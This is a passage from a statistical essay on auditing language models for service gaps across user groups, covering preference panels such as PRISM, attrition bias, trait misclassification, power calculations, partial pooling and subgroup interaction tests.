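Anyone can run the missing test, because the data are public. An auditor would draw 60 participants at random, rank the models, note the largest shift in rank and repeat this 1,000 times. If 300 of the random groups contained a shift of at least 7 places, the result for Asia would be unremarkable, but if only 5 did, it would deserve attention. The random groups should have the same mix of conversation types as the Asian participants, because the rankings also varied with conversation type. The model Zephyr, for example, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones.

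### Who gets to choose the model

In the third case study, Kirk and colleagues tested how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They repeatedly drew a group of people from the American sample and used the group's average ratings to select one of the 21 models. They then measured how well that model suited the whole sample and parts of it, using its average rating and how often people preferred it to the other models they saw. Groups of 10 made poor choices more often than groups of 100, and groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than groups of 100 drawn from the whole sample.

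Groups of 100 white Americans made choices that were better for the population on average than the choices of 100 people drawn from the whole sample, but worse for non-white Americans. White people make up most of the population, so their gains outweighed non-white people's losses. A developer who judged the groups only by average ratings would choose the all-white group.

No single model suited most people, and whichever one the developer chose, most would have preferred another at least some of the time. The most popular model won 45% of the times it appeared, usually against three others. Choosing at random would have given it 25%.

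The pattern was similar in the British sample. Kirk and colleagues warn that both samples were too small to be representative on traits they had not measured, so some of the differences could be noise. The groups may also have favoured different models because they talked about different things. The raters only chose among existing models. Training a new model on each group's feedback would test preference training more directly, but would be much more expensive.

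### What later panels add

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) trained models on the PRISM ratings. Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. The baseline was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a version trained on everyone's feedback 4.3 points higher than the baseline, and a version adapted to each person's own feedback 5.8 points higher. Most of the benefit came from pooled feedback, at least for the average participant. Models that instead received a description of the participant scored 3.6 points below the baseline, largely because they gave shorter answers.

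The experiment also tested two cheaper substitutes for asking people. The first was behaviour that logs record, such as which model a participant wrote to first and how much they wrote. It matched people's stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time, whereas ratings and willingness to pay agreed 72% of the time. The second was GPT-4o playing each participant from their profile. It ranked the four models in nearly the same order as people did overall, but it picked the individual's favourite only 40% of the time after reading their conversations and 32% after holding its own conversations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time.

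Larger panels give better evidence on group differences. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models in pairs. Both models in a pair received the same messages. Each of 22 demographic groups made at least 1,848 comparisons. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among Britons under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over.

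Some of this movement must be chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But the political and ethnic groups made similar numbers of comparisons, so chance should have affected their rankings about as much. That makes the age result more convincing than PRISM's regional shifts. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that representative panels matter.

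Even a real difference in rankings does not prove that a group is underserved. Older users could rank a model tenth and still find it excellent, if they think it is nearly as good as the nine above it. To measure what they lose, an auditor would compare their outcomes with the model they have to their outcomes with the one they rank first.

Panels can also miss a group's preferences when none of the available answers satisfies them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed everyday requests to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers, some written to express opposing values, such as traditional and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression,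 and matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

Zhang and colleagues found that four answers sampled from the same model included a traditional one for only 15% of requests on average. A religious user who has to rate four secular answers cannot show that they wanted a different kind, so an auditor could conclude that they are as well served as everyone else. Asking the model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so an auditor can compare how different groups judged the same answers.

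The traits a dataset records limit which groups an auditor can study. Neplenbroek and colleagues list age, education, ethnicity, gender and political stance for Community Alignment. PRISM also recorded English proficiency, but only 49 of its 1,500 participants described their English as intermediate or basic.

### Who is missing from the data

Selection starts with who uses the product, and that changes over time. Among ChatGPT users whose names OpenAI could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to the company's *How people are using ChatGPT*. If the newcomers asked for different things than earlier users did, the gap between men and women could change even if the model stayed the same. Some people are missing from the data entirely. For example, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors do not include people who reach AI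 only through WhatsApp or a search engine. If a model handles a language badly, the few speakers of that language who use the model may be those who also write good English.

A gap in service between two groups can seem to close because badly served users leave. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 users in January. The model meets 90% of the requests of well-served users and 40% of the requests of badly served users, perhaps because it misreads the second group's phrasing. Group A has 800 well-served users and 200 badly served ones, while group B has 500 of each. By June, 80% of the badly served users in both groups have left, and everyone else has stayed. Although the model has not changed, the average share of requests met has risen from 80% to 88% in group A and from 65% to 82% in group B, which narrows the gap from 15 percentage points to about 6.

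| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in January | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Requests met in January | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Users left in June | 840 | 600 | |
| Requests met in June | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| Requests met in January, for users who stayed until June | 88% | 82% | 6 points |

The last row shows that service for the users who stayed was just as good in January, so a developer who had released an update in March would be wrong to credit it with closing more than half of the gap. Another warning sign is that group B lost 40% of its users and group A only 16%.

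If the auditor has only the June data and the number of people who left, the range of possible gaps between the groups is wide, because the model might have met all of the missing users' requests or none of them. With one request counted per person, group A's success rate could be from 74% to 90%, and group B's from 49% to 89%. The gap could then be as large as 41 points in A's favour or 15 points in B's. Contacting a random sample of the people who left would narrow this range.

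Even in a randomized trial, an auditor can miss harm to a subgroup by dropping people who leave partway through. Suppose 1,000 second-language users get the old model and 1,000 get the new one. Everyone in the first group stays, and 600 finish their task. In the second group, 300 give up after a bad first reply, and 490 of the remaining 700 finish. Among those who stayed, 70% finished with the new model and 60% with the old one, so the new model looks 10 points better. Among everyone assigned to the new model, 49% finished, which is 11 points worse than the old one. Medical researchers call this second comparison an intention-to-treat analysis. Here it counts giving up as a failure, a rule the auditor should set before the trial.

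Panels also lose participants, and they lose them unevenly. About 35% of PRISM's participants returned for PRISM-X, but the rate was 49% among those who were 55 to 64 during PRISM and 27% among those who were 18 to 24. Only 5 of the 43 people who had not finished secondary school returned. The returning sample still resembled the original on most traits, because these groups were small or the differences partly offset each other, but it included almost nobody an auditor could study to learn about people with little schooling.

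Ratings in a live product come only from users who choose to give them, so two equally satisfied groups can have different ratings. Suppose that 70% of users in each group are satisfied. In group A, 2% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users give a rating. In group B, 2% of satisfied users give one, but only 1% of dissatisfied users do, perhaps because they find it harder to explain a complaint in English. Group A's ratings will be 70% positive and group B's 82%. Asking for ratings after a random sample of conversations helps if most people respond. Weighting the answers to match the full user base can correct for differences in recorded traits, such as age, but not for dissatisfied users' greater reluctance to reply.

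Finally, the auditor may know only the traits that users disclose. PRISM surveyed all 1,500 participants, and 86 preferred not to state their ethnicity, though only one withheld their age. In chat logs, people mention a trait when it seems relevant. Someone may say that English is their second language when they want an email proofread, but not when they ask about a rash. If the model is better at proofreading than at medicine, the second-language users an auditor can identify will seem better served than second-language users are overall.

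### Guessing traits from names, location or text

An auditor who cannot ask users about their traits may try to infer them. Platform reports often infer gender from first names, for example. Let a be the share of users labelled as group A who really belong to it, and b the corresponding share for group B. If the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with how well the users were served, then

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

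When some users are mislabelled, each labelled group contains members of the other, so the measured gap between the group averages is smaller than the true gap. If a and b are the fractions of each labelled group that truly belong to it, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by a + b − 1. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7. Labels that are no better than guessing give a + b = 1, so the measured gap is zero whatever the true gap is.

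Classifier errors shrink the measured gap much more when the group is small. Suppose 5% of users write in a second language, and a classifier correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. Of every 1,000 users, it flags 45 second-language users and 95 others. Only 32% of the flagged users belong to the group, so a true gap of 20 points between second-language users and everyone else shrinks to about 6 points between flagged and unflagged users.

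Errors in classifying users can create a gap where none exists if they are correlated with the outcome. Suppose that first- and second-language users both write clearly three quarters of the time, and that the model succeeds on 90% of clear messages and 50% of unclear ones. Both groups then have a success rate of 80%. If a classifier attributes every clear message to a first-language user and every unclear one to a second-language user, the auditor will measure a 40-point gap and may blame it on language, when it is due to clarity.

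Location can mislead in a similar way. An auditor who guesses ethnicity from neighbourhood will count Black users in mostly white areas as white. If those users are also richer and better served than other Black users, the measured gap will partly reflect income. The link between label and outcome is strongest when the outcome itself defines the groups. Fu and colleagues, for example, classed people as minority users because they gave low ratings, so comparing the two groups' average satisfaction would be circular.

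To find out which kind of error is present, the auditor can ask a random sample of users for their actual traits. The auditor then checks whether, within each true group, the classifier makes mistakes equally often for users whose requests succeeded and users whose requests failed. If it does, the auditor can divide the measured gap by a + b − 1, although this also magnifies the sampling error, by a factor of about 3 in the example with 5% second-language users. If it does not, the auditor should estimate the gap from the users who reported their own traits.

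### Sensitive data under EU law

European Union law gives extra protection to data about traits such as ethnicity, religion, political opinions and health. Age and first language are personal data but don't get this extra protection. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The official proposal to amend the Act, in a Council of the EU document, proposed extending this permission to "providers and deployers of all AI systems and models", with appropriate safeguards. The final amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the amendment as widening the legal basis for processing this data when strictly necessary.

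The amended AI Act keeps general data protection law in force alongside the new permission in Article 4a (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An auditor should therefore be ready to explain why less sensitive data would not have been enough. The rules may change again, since the member states agreed their position in October 2026 on a separate bill that would make more personal data available for training AI (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

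## Planning for small groups

When an audit finds no gap for a small group, the model may serve that group well, or the audit may have had too few users to detect one. An auditor can judge the risk of missing a gap in advance by calculating the audit's power, the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Researchers conventionally aim for a power of at least 80%.

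### How many users an interaction needs

Suppose a developer randomly assigns half of N users to an old model and half to a new one, and each user gives one conversation a rating out of 100. Let σ be the standard deviation of ratings among users of the same group and model, here 25 points. The average rating in each half has a variance (squared standard error) of σ²/(N/2). The difference between the two averages estimates the new model's overall effect. This difference has a variance of 4σ²/N, so its standard error is 2σ/√N.

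To estimate an interaction, the auditor subtracts one group's effect from another's, which involves four averages instead of two. If a subgroup makes up a share p of users, each model has pN/2 users from the subgroup and (1 − p)N/2 others. The four variances add up to

4σ²/(pN) + 4σ²/((1 − p)N) = 4σ²/(N p(1 − p))

and the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√(N p(1 − p)). Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, derive the same formula for medical trials.

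An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of studies would find no significant difference. For 80% power, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Detecting a 5-point difference therefore requires a standard error of about 1.8 points. That takes 784 users for the overall effect, 3,136 for an interaction between equal halves, and about 16,500 for an interaction when the subgroup is 5% of users.

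Detecting a service gap takes fewer users than detecting an interaction, because it compares only two averages from one model. The standard error of a service gap is σ/√(N p(1 − p)), half that of an interaction.

| Subgroup's share of users | Users needed for a 5-point service gap | Users needed for a 5-point interaction | Subgroup members needed for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 784 | 3,136 | 1,568 |
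| 20% | 1,225 | 4,900 | 980 |
| 5% | 4,126 | 16,505 | 825 |
| 1% | 19,798 | 79,192 | 792 |

The last column never falls below 784. When the subgroup is small, the estimate for everyone else is precise, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the subgroup, which needs about as many members as the overall comparison needs users. Yes-or-no outcomes vary more than these ratings. At a 75% success rate, σ is 43 points, which triples every number in the table.

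Interactions are also often smaller than overall effects. Andrew Gelman's rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) assumes that they are half the size. In a balanced study, the interaction has twice the standard error of the overall effect, as Gelman explains in a 2023 post with the same title. With half the effect and twice the standard error, a study needs 4² = 16 times as many users, or 12,544 in the example. A study with 80% power for the overall effect has only about 10% power for such an interaction.

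Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a similar case in which researchers have measured an effect in one group and expect it to be 70% smaller in another. To show the difference, they need four times as many people per cell as in the first study, and four cells instead of two. If the first study had 100 participants, the new one needs 800.

Few medical trials are large enough to reliably detect differences between subgroups. In *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses*, Desai, Pieper and Mahaffey (2014) imagine a breast cancer trial with 80% power to detect a drug's overall effect. If the drug helped only patients with high-grade tumours, they estimate that the trial would have a 48% chance of detecting the difference if half the patients had such tumours, and a 40% chance if 70% did. They warn that researchers who find no interaction in such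 a trial may wrongly conclude that the drug works equally well for everyone.

### How crossed traits empty the cells

A model can serve both older users and second-language users well on average and still fail older people who write in a second language. To look for such failures, an auditor might cross four age bands, three genders, three levels of schooling and four levels of English, which makes 144 strata. A panel of 1,500 then has about ten people per stratum. If five of them use each model, the standard error of the new model's effect in that stratum is about 16 points, and the study has 80% power only if the effect is at least about 44 points.

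Real panels are less evenly spread. PRISM has 49 participants with intermediate or basic English. If these are two of the four levels of English, they account for 72 of the 144 strata, and at least 23 of those 72 would be empty.

The number of strata multiplies with each added trait. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) combine three yes-or-no traits with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities and get 2,592 groups, before counting age. Even with only 144 strata and equal recruitment from each, an auditor would need about 114,000 users to have 80% power to detect a 5-point interaction between one stratum and everyone else. Testing all 144 would also produce about seven significant results by chance if no differences existed, a problem the next section addresses.

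### Why significant estimates from small groups are too large

Suppose the model's true service gap for a group is 2 points, and the auditor estimates it with a standard error of 5 points, roughly what a sample of 25 users would give. Only estimates beyond 9.8 points in either direction are significant, so any significant estimate is at least 4.9 times the size of the true gap. The study has about 7% power. Its significant estimates have an average magnitude of nearly 12 points, and 13% of them have the wrong sign. An estimate with the wrong sign would lead the auditor to report that the model favours a group it serves slightly worse.

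Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these magnitude and sign errors, and recommend calculating how likely and how large they are both before and after collecting data. In a 2017 post, *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis (“power calculations”)*, Gelman compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to overpay. Researchers who report only significant results likewise select the estimates that sampling error has inflated.

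The calculation requires a guess at the true gap, which should come from other evidence, such as earlier audits. If the true gap in the example were 12 points instead of 2, the study would have 67% power and an estimate of 12 would be accurate. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman has since described these calculations as mainly rhetorical and not for practical use, although the 2014 paper recommends them much more forcefully. They are a poor way to correct a particular estimate, because the correction depends so heavily on the guess, but they are more useful for rejecting a design. If every plausible gap is under 5 points and the standard error will be 5, the auditor should recruit more people or study fewer groups.

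### Many answers from one person or profile

The sample sizes above assume one rating per user. When the same person or simulated profile supplies many answers, those answers resemble each other, and each extra one adds less information. Let k be the number of people, m the number of answers from each, and ρ the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between people. The variance of a group's average is then

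(σ²/(km)) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

If 50 people each give 20 ratings and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 ratings provide about as much information as 208 independent ones. More ratings from the same people would help little, because they could never provide more information than 50/0.2 = 250 independent ratings.

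Even a small ρ matters when each profile supplies many answers. In the earlier example of an audit with simulated profiles, accuracy varied between profiles with a standard deviation of 5 points. At an average accuracy of 75%, ρ is only 0.013. But if one profile gives 1,000 answers, the design effect is about 14, and the answers are equivalent to about 70 independent ones. The standard error of the gap between two such profiles is 7.3 points, while treating the answers as independent would give 1.9. Spreading the 1,000 answers in each group over 20 profiles reduces the true standard error to 2.5 points without adding queries.

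Power calculations in language-model research don't always account for correlation between repeated answers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) planned for 796 answers per condition to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 57%. The paper acknowledges that this figure assumed independent observations and was only an approximate benchmark for its repeated measurements. If each prompt appeared in one condition and supplied ten answers, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between answers to the same prompt, the study would need 1,512 answers per condition.

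Averaging within each person or profile first, as recommended earlier for usage logs, also avoids this problem. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averaged the scores from about two billion data points for each named entity before testing, so its sample size was the number of entities. For more complicated designs, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) recommends estimating power by simulation. The auditor invents a dataset with a known gap and realistic variation between people, analyses it with the mixed model planned for the real data, and repeats this many times. The power is the share of runs in which the gap is significant.

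### Partial pooling

An auditor with 25 users from a group has two obvious ways to estimate how well the model serves it. Using only the group's own data gives a noisy answer, and assuming that the group resembles everyone else ignores the data. Partial pooling combines the two:

estimated difference = w × observed difference, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of users in the group, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true differences from the overall average. (This τ is unrelated to the conditional effect τ(x).) The weight w depends on how large the variation between groups is relative to the sampling error in this group's average.

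With τ = 3 and σ = 25, suppose the auditor observes a group 10 points below average.

| Users in the group | Weight on the group's own data | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26% | −2.6 | −7.7 to 2.4 |
| 100 | 59% | −5.9 | −9.7 to −2.1 |
| 1,000 | 94% | −9.4 | −10.8 to −7.9 |

With 25 users, the sampling error is 5 points, so a group can easily score 10 points below average by chance. A true difference of 10 points would be more than three times the typical difference between groups, so chance probably explains most of the shortfall. With 1,000 users, the sampling error is under 1 point, and chance can't explain much of it. Partial pooling also shrinks the exaggerated estimates described above. For a group whose true gap was 2 points, the typical significant estimate would fall from 12 points to 3.2.

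The auditor can estimate τ² by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the observed group averages. For example, if the averages for groups of 25 users have a standard deviation of 5.8 points and a sampling variance of 25, then τ² is about 34 − 25 = 9, so τ is about 3 points. This estimate is unreliable when there are few groups, so the auditor should check whether the conclusions change under other plausible values of τ.

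The sampling variance for the effect of switching models is 4σ²/n instead of σ²/n, because only half the group uses each model. With 25 users and the same τ, w falls to 8%. Statisticians use the same approach for subgroups in medical trials. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence, from identical late-stage trials, that pooled estimates can predict subgroup results better than separate ones.

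### Pooling across crossed traits

With 144 strata, pulling every stratum towards the overall average would waste what the panel shows about each trait. A multilevel model instead describes a stratum's average as

α + a(age) + b(gender) + c(schooling) + d(English) + u(stratum)

where α is the overall average, the next four terms are the effects of single traits, and u is whatever is particular to that combination. The panel has many people for most levels of each trait, so it can estimate those effects fairly well. The model then pulls each stratum towards the sum of its trait effects.

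Suppose the overall average is 70, older users rate 3 points lower and second-language users rate 4 points lower. The model then predicts 63 for a stratum of older second-language users. If ten such people give an average of 50 and the standard deviation of u is 3, their own data get a weight of 13%, and the estimate is 63 − 0.13 × 13 ≈ 61. If the stratum is empty, the estimate is 63, but it comes entirely from other people's ratings and is not evidence about that combination of traits. To study τ(x), the auditor adds a second set of terms for how each trait changes the effect of the new model.

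Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested how much such pooling helps. On a benchmark with 34 types of task, pulling estimates towards a common average barely improved on using each type's own data alone. The gains generally came from pulling each estimate towards a prediction based on other information, such as how often earlier models had answered the same questions correctly.

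They also treated PRISM's 68,371 ratings as the full traffic of a service and estimated satisfaction from random samples of 10%. Their categories were 63 combinations of model and conversation type, not user groups. Estimates based only on each category's own ratings had a typical error of 2.5 points on the 100-point scale. The error fell to 1.5 points when they pooled data across categories and added a judge model's scores and facts about the conversations, such as answer length. In one sample, the average interval for the quarter of categories with the least precise estimates narrowed from 15 points to 7. These sparse categories also had the lowest satisfaction, so pulling their estimates towards the overall average without other information could have made them look better than they were.

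### Does pooling hide groups that are really failed?

Pooling can understate how badly a language model serves a small group. If the true gap is 10 points and the audit includes 25 of the group's members, the pooled estimate will average only 2.6 points. For a group of 1,000 with the same gap, the estimate would average 9.4 points, and the group would go to the top of the developer's list. Failures particular to a combination of traits are the hardest to detect, because the pooling model shrinks u almost to zero in small strata.

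The intervals are also unreliable for such a group. In the example, the 95% interval for a group with 25 users would include a true gap of 10 points in only about 4% of samples. The 95% coverage is an average over groups whose differences follow the assumed distribution, and this group is far from typical. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), which estimates results for small groups of pupils in large educational surveys, similarly found that a standard pooled model gave efficient but overconfident estimates. Its alternative method gives up some precision for more realistic intervals.

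Defenders of pooling reply that the auditor doesn't know which groups are truly 10 points worse off. If τ really is 3, fewer than one group in a thousand is, and most of the groups that appear that far behind do so because of sampling noise. A developer that trusted the raw figures would spend most of its effort on false alarms. When an auditor has reason to expect a few severe failures among many small differences, a normal distribution for the true differences is the wrong choice. A distribution with heavier tails shrinks the estimates for ordinary groups strongly and those for extreme groups much less.

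I find the reply convincing about estimation but less so about what the developer should do next.

With a pooled estimate of −2.6, there is still about an 85% probability that the group is worse served than average and an 18% probability that the gap exceeds 5 points. Those odds could justify collecting more data if missing an underserved group would be worse than investigating a false alarm. Auditors should therefore publish each group's raw average and number of users alongside the pooled estimate.

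### The smallest group in which a gap can be shown

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how many bad outcomes a group must have before its rate differs significantly from everyone else's. They studied yes-or-no decisions by classifiers, but the arithmetic also applies to failed requests. If 30% of requests fail overall, a group of ten needs at least six failures. If 50% fail, it needs nine. If 90% fail, a group needs at least 35 members to show a significant difference even when all its requests fail, because its failure rate can be at most 10 points above the average.

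Many audits instead flag any gap above a fixed size. Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a 10-point threshold on 20 random splits of criminal-risk data. For one small group, the threshold indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result in all of them. In large groups, their test could also detect real gaps smaller than the threshold.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measured how detection improves with group size. In simulated data, a classifier correctly approved 85% of qualified people in a reference group and 70% in the disadvantaged groups. The test detected this 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when a group had 5 qualified members and in about 95% when it had 120.

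The paper recommends calling a group "unresolved" when the audit finds no significant gap, and reporting the smallest gap the audit could have detected. When auditors suspect harm in a group too small to test, it advises them to examine how the system makes decisions. In a chat audit, this could mean reading the group's failed conversations, testing its dialect with simulated profiles, and checking whether the preference data included any raters from the group.

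### The burden of proof

If an audit clears a model whenever it finds no significant gap, a developer can pass by collecting little data on small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness measure should neither hold small groups to a lower standard nor discourage data collection.

One measure that has been criticised multiplies each group's gap by its share of the data. A 70-point gap then scores 0.7 points for a group with a 1% share and 14 points for one with a 20% share. If the tolerance is 1 point, the model passes for the 1% group however badly it serves that group. Gathering more data on the group raises its share, which can only make passing harder.

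Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests of whether a model serves every group adequately, for example with a success rate of at least 70%. The starting assumption is that it does in the optimist test and that it doesn't in the pessimist test, and either assumption stands until the data show otherwise. Both tests use a 90% interval around each group's success rate.

| Users in the group | Observed success rate | 90% interval | Optimist's verdict | Pessimist's verdict |
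|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 44% to 76% | Pass | Fail |
| 1,000 | 60% | 57% to 63% | Fail | Fail |
| 25 | 80% | 67% to 93% | Pass | Fail |
| 1,000 | 80% | 78% to 82% | Pass | Pass |

A developer whose model succeeds for 60% of a group does better on the optimist's test with 25 users than with 1,000. The pessimist's test gives a developer whose model succeeds for 80% a reason to collect more data, but a good model can fail it merely because a group is rare. For very small groups, neither test should use the simple interval, which has zero width if the model succeeds for all ten members of a group. The small-sample method of Ferrara and colleagues avoids this problem.

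Himmelreich and colleagues looked for the optimist's perverse incentive in standard fairness datasets and did not find it. The optimist's score tended to rise as they added training data, but that data also improved the models. Collecting more ratings of a finished model doesn't change the model, so an auditor could still have a strong incentive not to collect them.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest that the burden of proof depend on who is making the claim. An outside auditor who accuses a model of unfairness should have to demonstrate it, while a developer who wants to call its own model fair might start by assuming it is unfair. The data for a group may meet neither standard of proof, in which case the audit should leave the question open and state how many more users would settle it.

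### Oversampling

The most direct remedy is to make the small group a larger share of the panel than it is of users. For a group that makes up 5% of users, detecting a 5-point interaction takes 3,136 people if the group fills half the panel, compared with about 16,500 if the panel matches the user population.

Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient split samples each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes. Equal numbers are therefore best only when outcomes vary equally in both groups. If a model succeeds on 90% of group A's requests and 60% of group B's, the standard deviations are 30 and 49 points, so 62% of the sample should come from B, regardless of B's share of users.

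To estimate the overall effect from such a panel, the auditor has to weight the groups back to their real shares, here 5% and 95%. Weighting reduces precision, so the 3,136 people give an estimate about as precise as 1,730 people drawn at random from all users would. That is still more than twice the 784 needed for the overall effect.

Fixing the number of recruits from each group in advance also protects against a wrong guess about the group's share. Without quotas, an auditor who expects a 10% share and plans for 80% power will have only about 53% power if the true share is 5%. Reichmann and colleagues found in simulations that fixed quotas kept power at 80%, but enlarging the sample partway through did not always. With quotas, however, recruiters may have to turn people away and wait longer to fill the places for rarer groups.

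Oversampling works only if the auditor selects people by their traits and knows each person's chance of selection. Choosing conversations because users complained would exaggerate the failures. Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this with data from PRISM. They sampled answers at about twice the usual rate if participants had rejected them, then ignored the difference in sampling rates. As the sample grew, the bias persisted and the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

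Having each person rate both models further reduces the number of people needed, because each person's general tendency to rate high or low cancels out. If a person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them has the same standard deviation as a single rating, so detecting an interaction takes only as many people as detecting a service gap of the same size. A panel of 784 people, 392 of them from the small group, could then detect a 5-point interaction.

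## Testing groups named in advance

Suppose an auditor has randomly assigned enough users to an old and a new model and has named two groups to compare. The most common mistake is to test the new model's effect in each group separately. For example, the new model might raise ratings by 5 points among first-language users and by 3 points among second-language users, each with a standard error of 2. The first effect is significant (p = 0.01) and the second is not (p = 0.13), so the auditor reports that the new model helps only first-language users. But the two effects differ by 2 points, and that difference has a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 and a p value of about 0.48. If both groups had gained equally, nearly half of such studies would still show a difference at least this large.

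### The interaction test

The right calculation tests the difference itself:

z = (effect in A − effect in B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The usual threshold of 1.96 applies. A regression gives the same test:

Y = α + β₁M + β₂G + β₃MG + e

M is 1 for users of the new model, G is 1 for members of the group, and β₃ is the interaction. To test more than two groups at once, such as four age bands, the auditor can add up (effect − average effect)²/SE² over the bands. The average gives more weight to precise estimates. If the true effect were the same in all four bands, this total would exceed 7.8 in 5% of studies.

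Testing two groups separately often gives a significant result for one and not the other, even when both gain the same amount. If each test has 80% power, this happens in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of studies, and with 50% power it happens in half. Separate tests can also miss a real difference. If one group gains 3 points and the other loses 3, each with a standard error of 2, neither effect is significant, but the 6-point difference between them is (p = 0.03).

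Medical researchers have often claimed subgroup effects without reporting an interaction test. Sun, Briel and colleagues (2009), in *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, cite a review of 27 surgical trials that tested 54 subgroup hypotheses. The trials' investigators claimed a subgroup effect for 39 of the hypotheses but reported an interaction test for only 3. Sun and colleagues also warn against forming groups from anything measured after random assignment, because the treatment may have influenced it. In a chat audit, this rules out comparing the models among "users who sent more than five messages", because bad answers may lead people to send more messages or to give up.

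In *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials*, Fingerhut, Uranues and colleagues (2024) analyzed their trial of a patch meant to prevent leaks after surgeons remove part of the pancreas. Leaks occurred in 16% of patients with the patch and 23% without it, a difference that could have been chance (p = 0.12). Among patients whose wounds were closed by hand, the rates were 10% with the patch and 26% without it (p = 0.014). Among those with stapled wounds, the rate was 21% with or without it. The reported p value for the interaction was 0.034, weaker evidence than the 0.014 from the hand-sewn group alone. Applying the formula above to the published counts gives about 0.07, which is weaker still.

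### Aspirin and star signs

Even a significant interaction can mislead when researchers had many groups to choose from. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) illustrated this with astrology. The trial enrolled 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks and randomly assigned half to take aspirin for a month. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group and 11.8% of the placebo group had died of vascular causes. Aspirin cut the odds of death by 23%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

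The researchers then divided the patients by birth sign. Among those born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% (standard error 13), while among everyone else it cut them by 28% (standard error 5). The EBCTCG, a collaboration that pools breast cancer trials, reports 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 with placebo for the two signs. That leaves 654 with aspirin and 869 with placebo among the other ten signs.

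An interaction test on these figures gives a p value below 0.01. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, so the probability that at least one pair would give a result this extreme by chance is much higher than the p value.

In the trial, aspirin seemed not to reduce deaths among people with diabetes or people who had already had a heart attack. Its apparent effect in these two subgroups differed from its effect in other patients about as much as it did for Geminis and Libras. The ISIS-2 group did not believe the result for people with a previous heart attack, because aspirin clearly prevented further heart attacks among them (38 of 1,454 on aspirin had one, against 66 of 1,483 on placebo). The group advised doctors to use a trial's overall result as the best guide to whether a treatment helps a given subgroup, and as a rougher guide to how much it helps.

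Auditors can follow that advice only in part. A drug that saves lives overall will usually help most kinds of patient, at least once doctors have excluded those it is known to endanger. But users can want opposite things from a language model, as in the earlier example of short and long answers. An auditor therefore has less reason than a doctor to assume that every group's effect has the same sign as the average, but just as much reason to suspect that an apparent difference between groups is due to chance.

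### How false findings accumulate

If no groups differ, the probability that k independent tests give at least one significant result is

1 − (1 − α)^k

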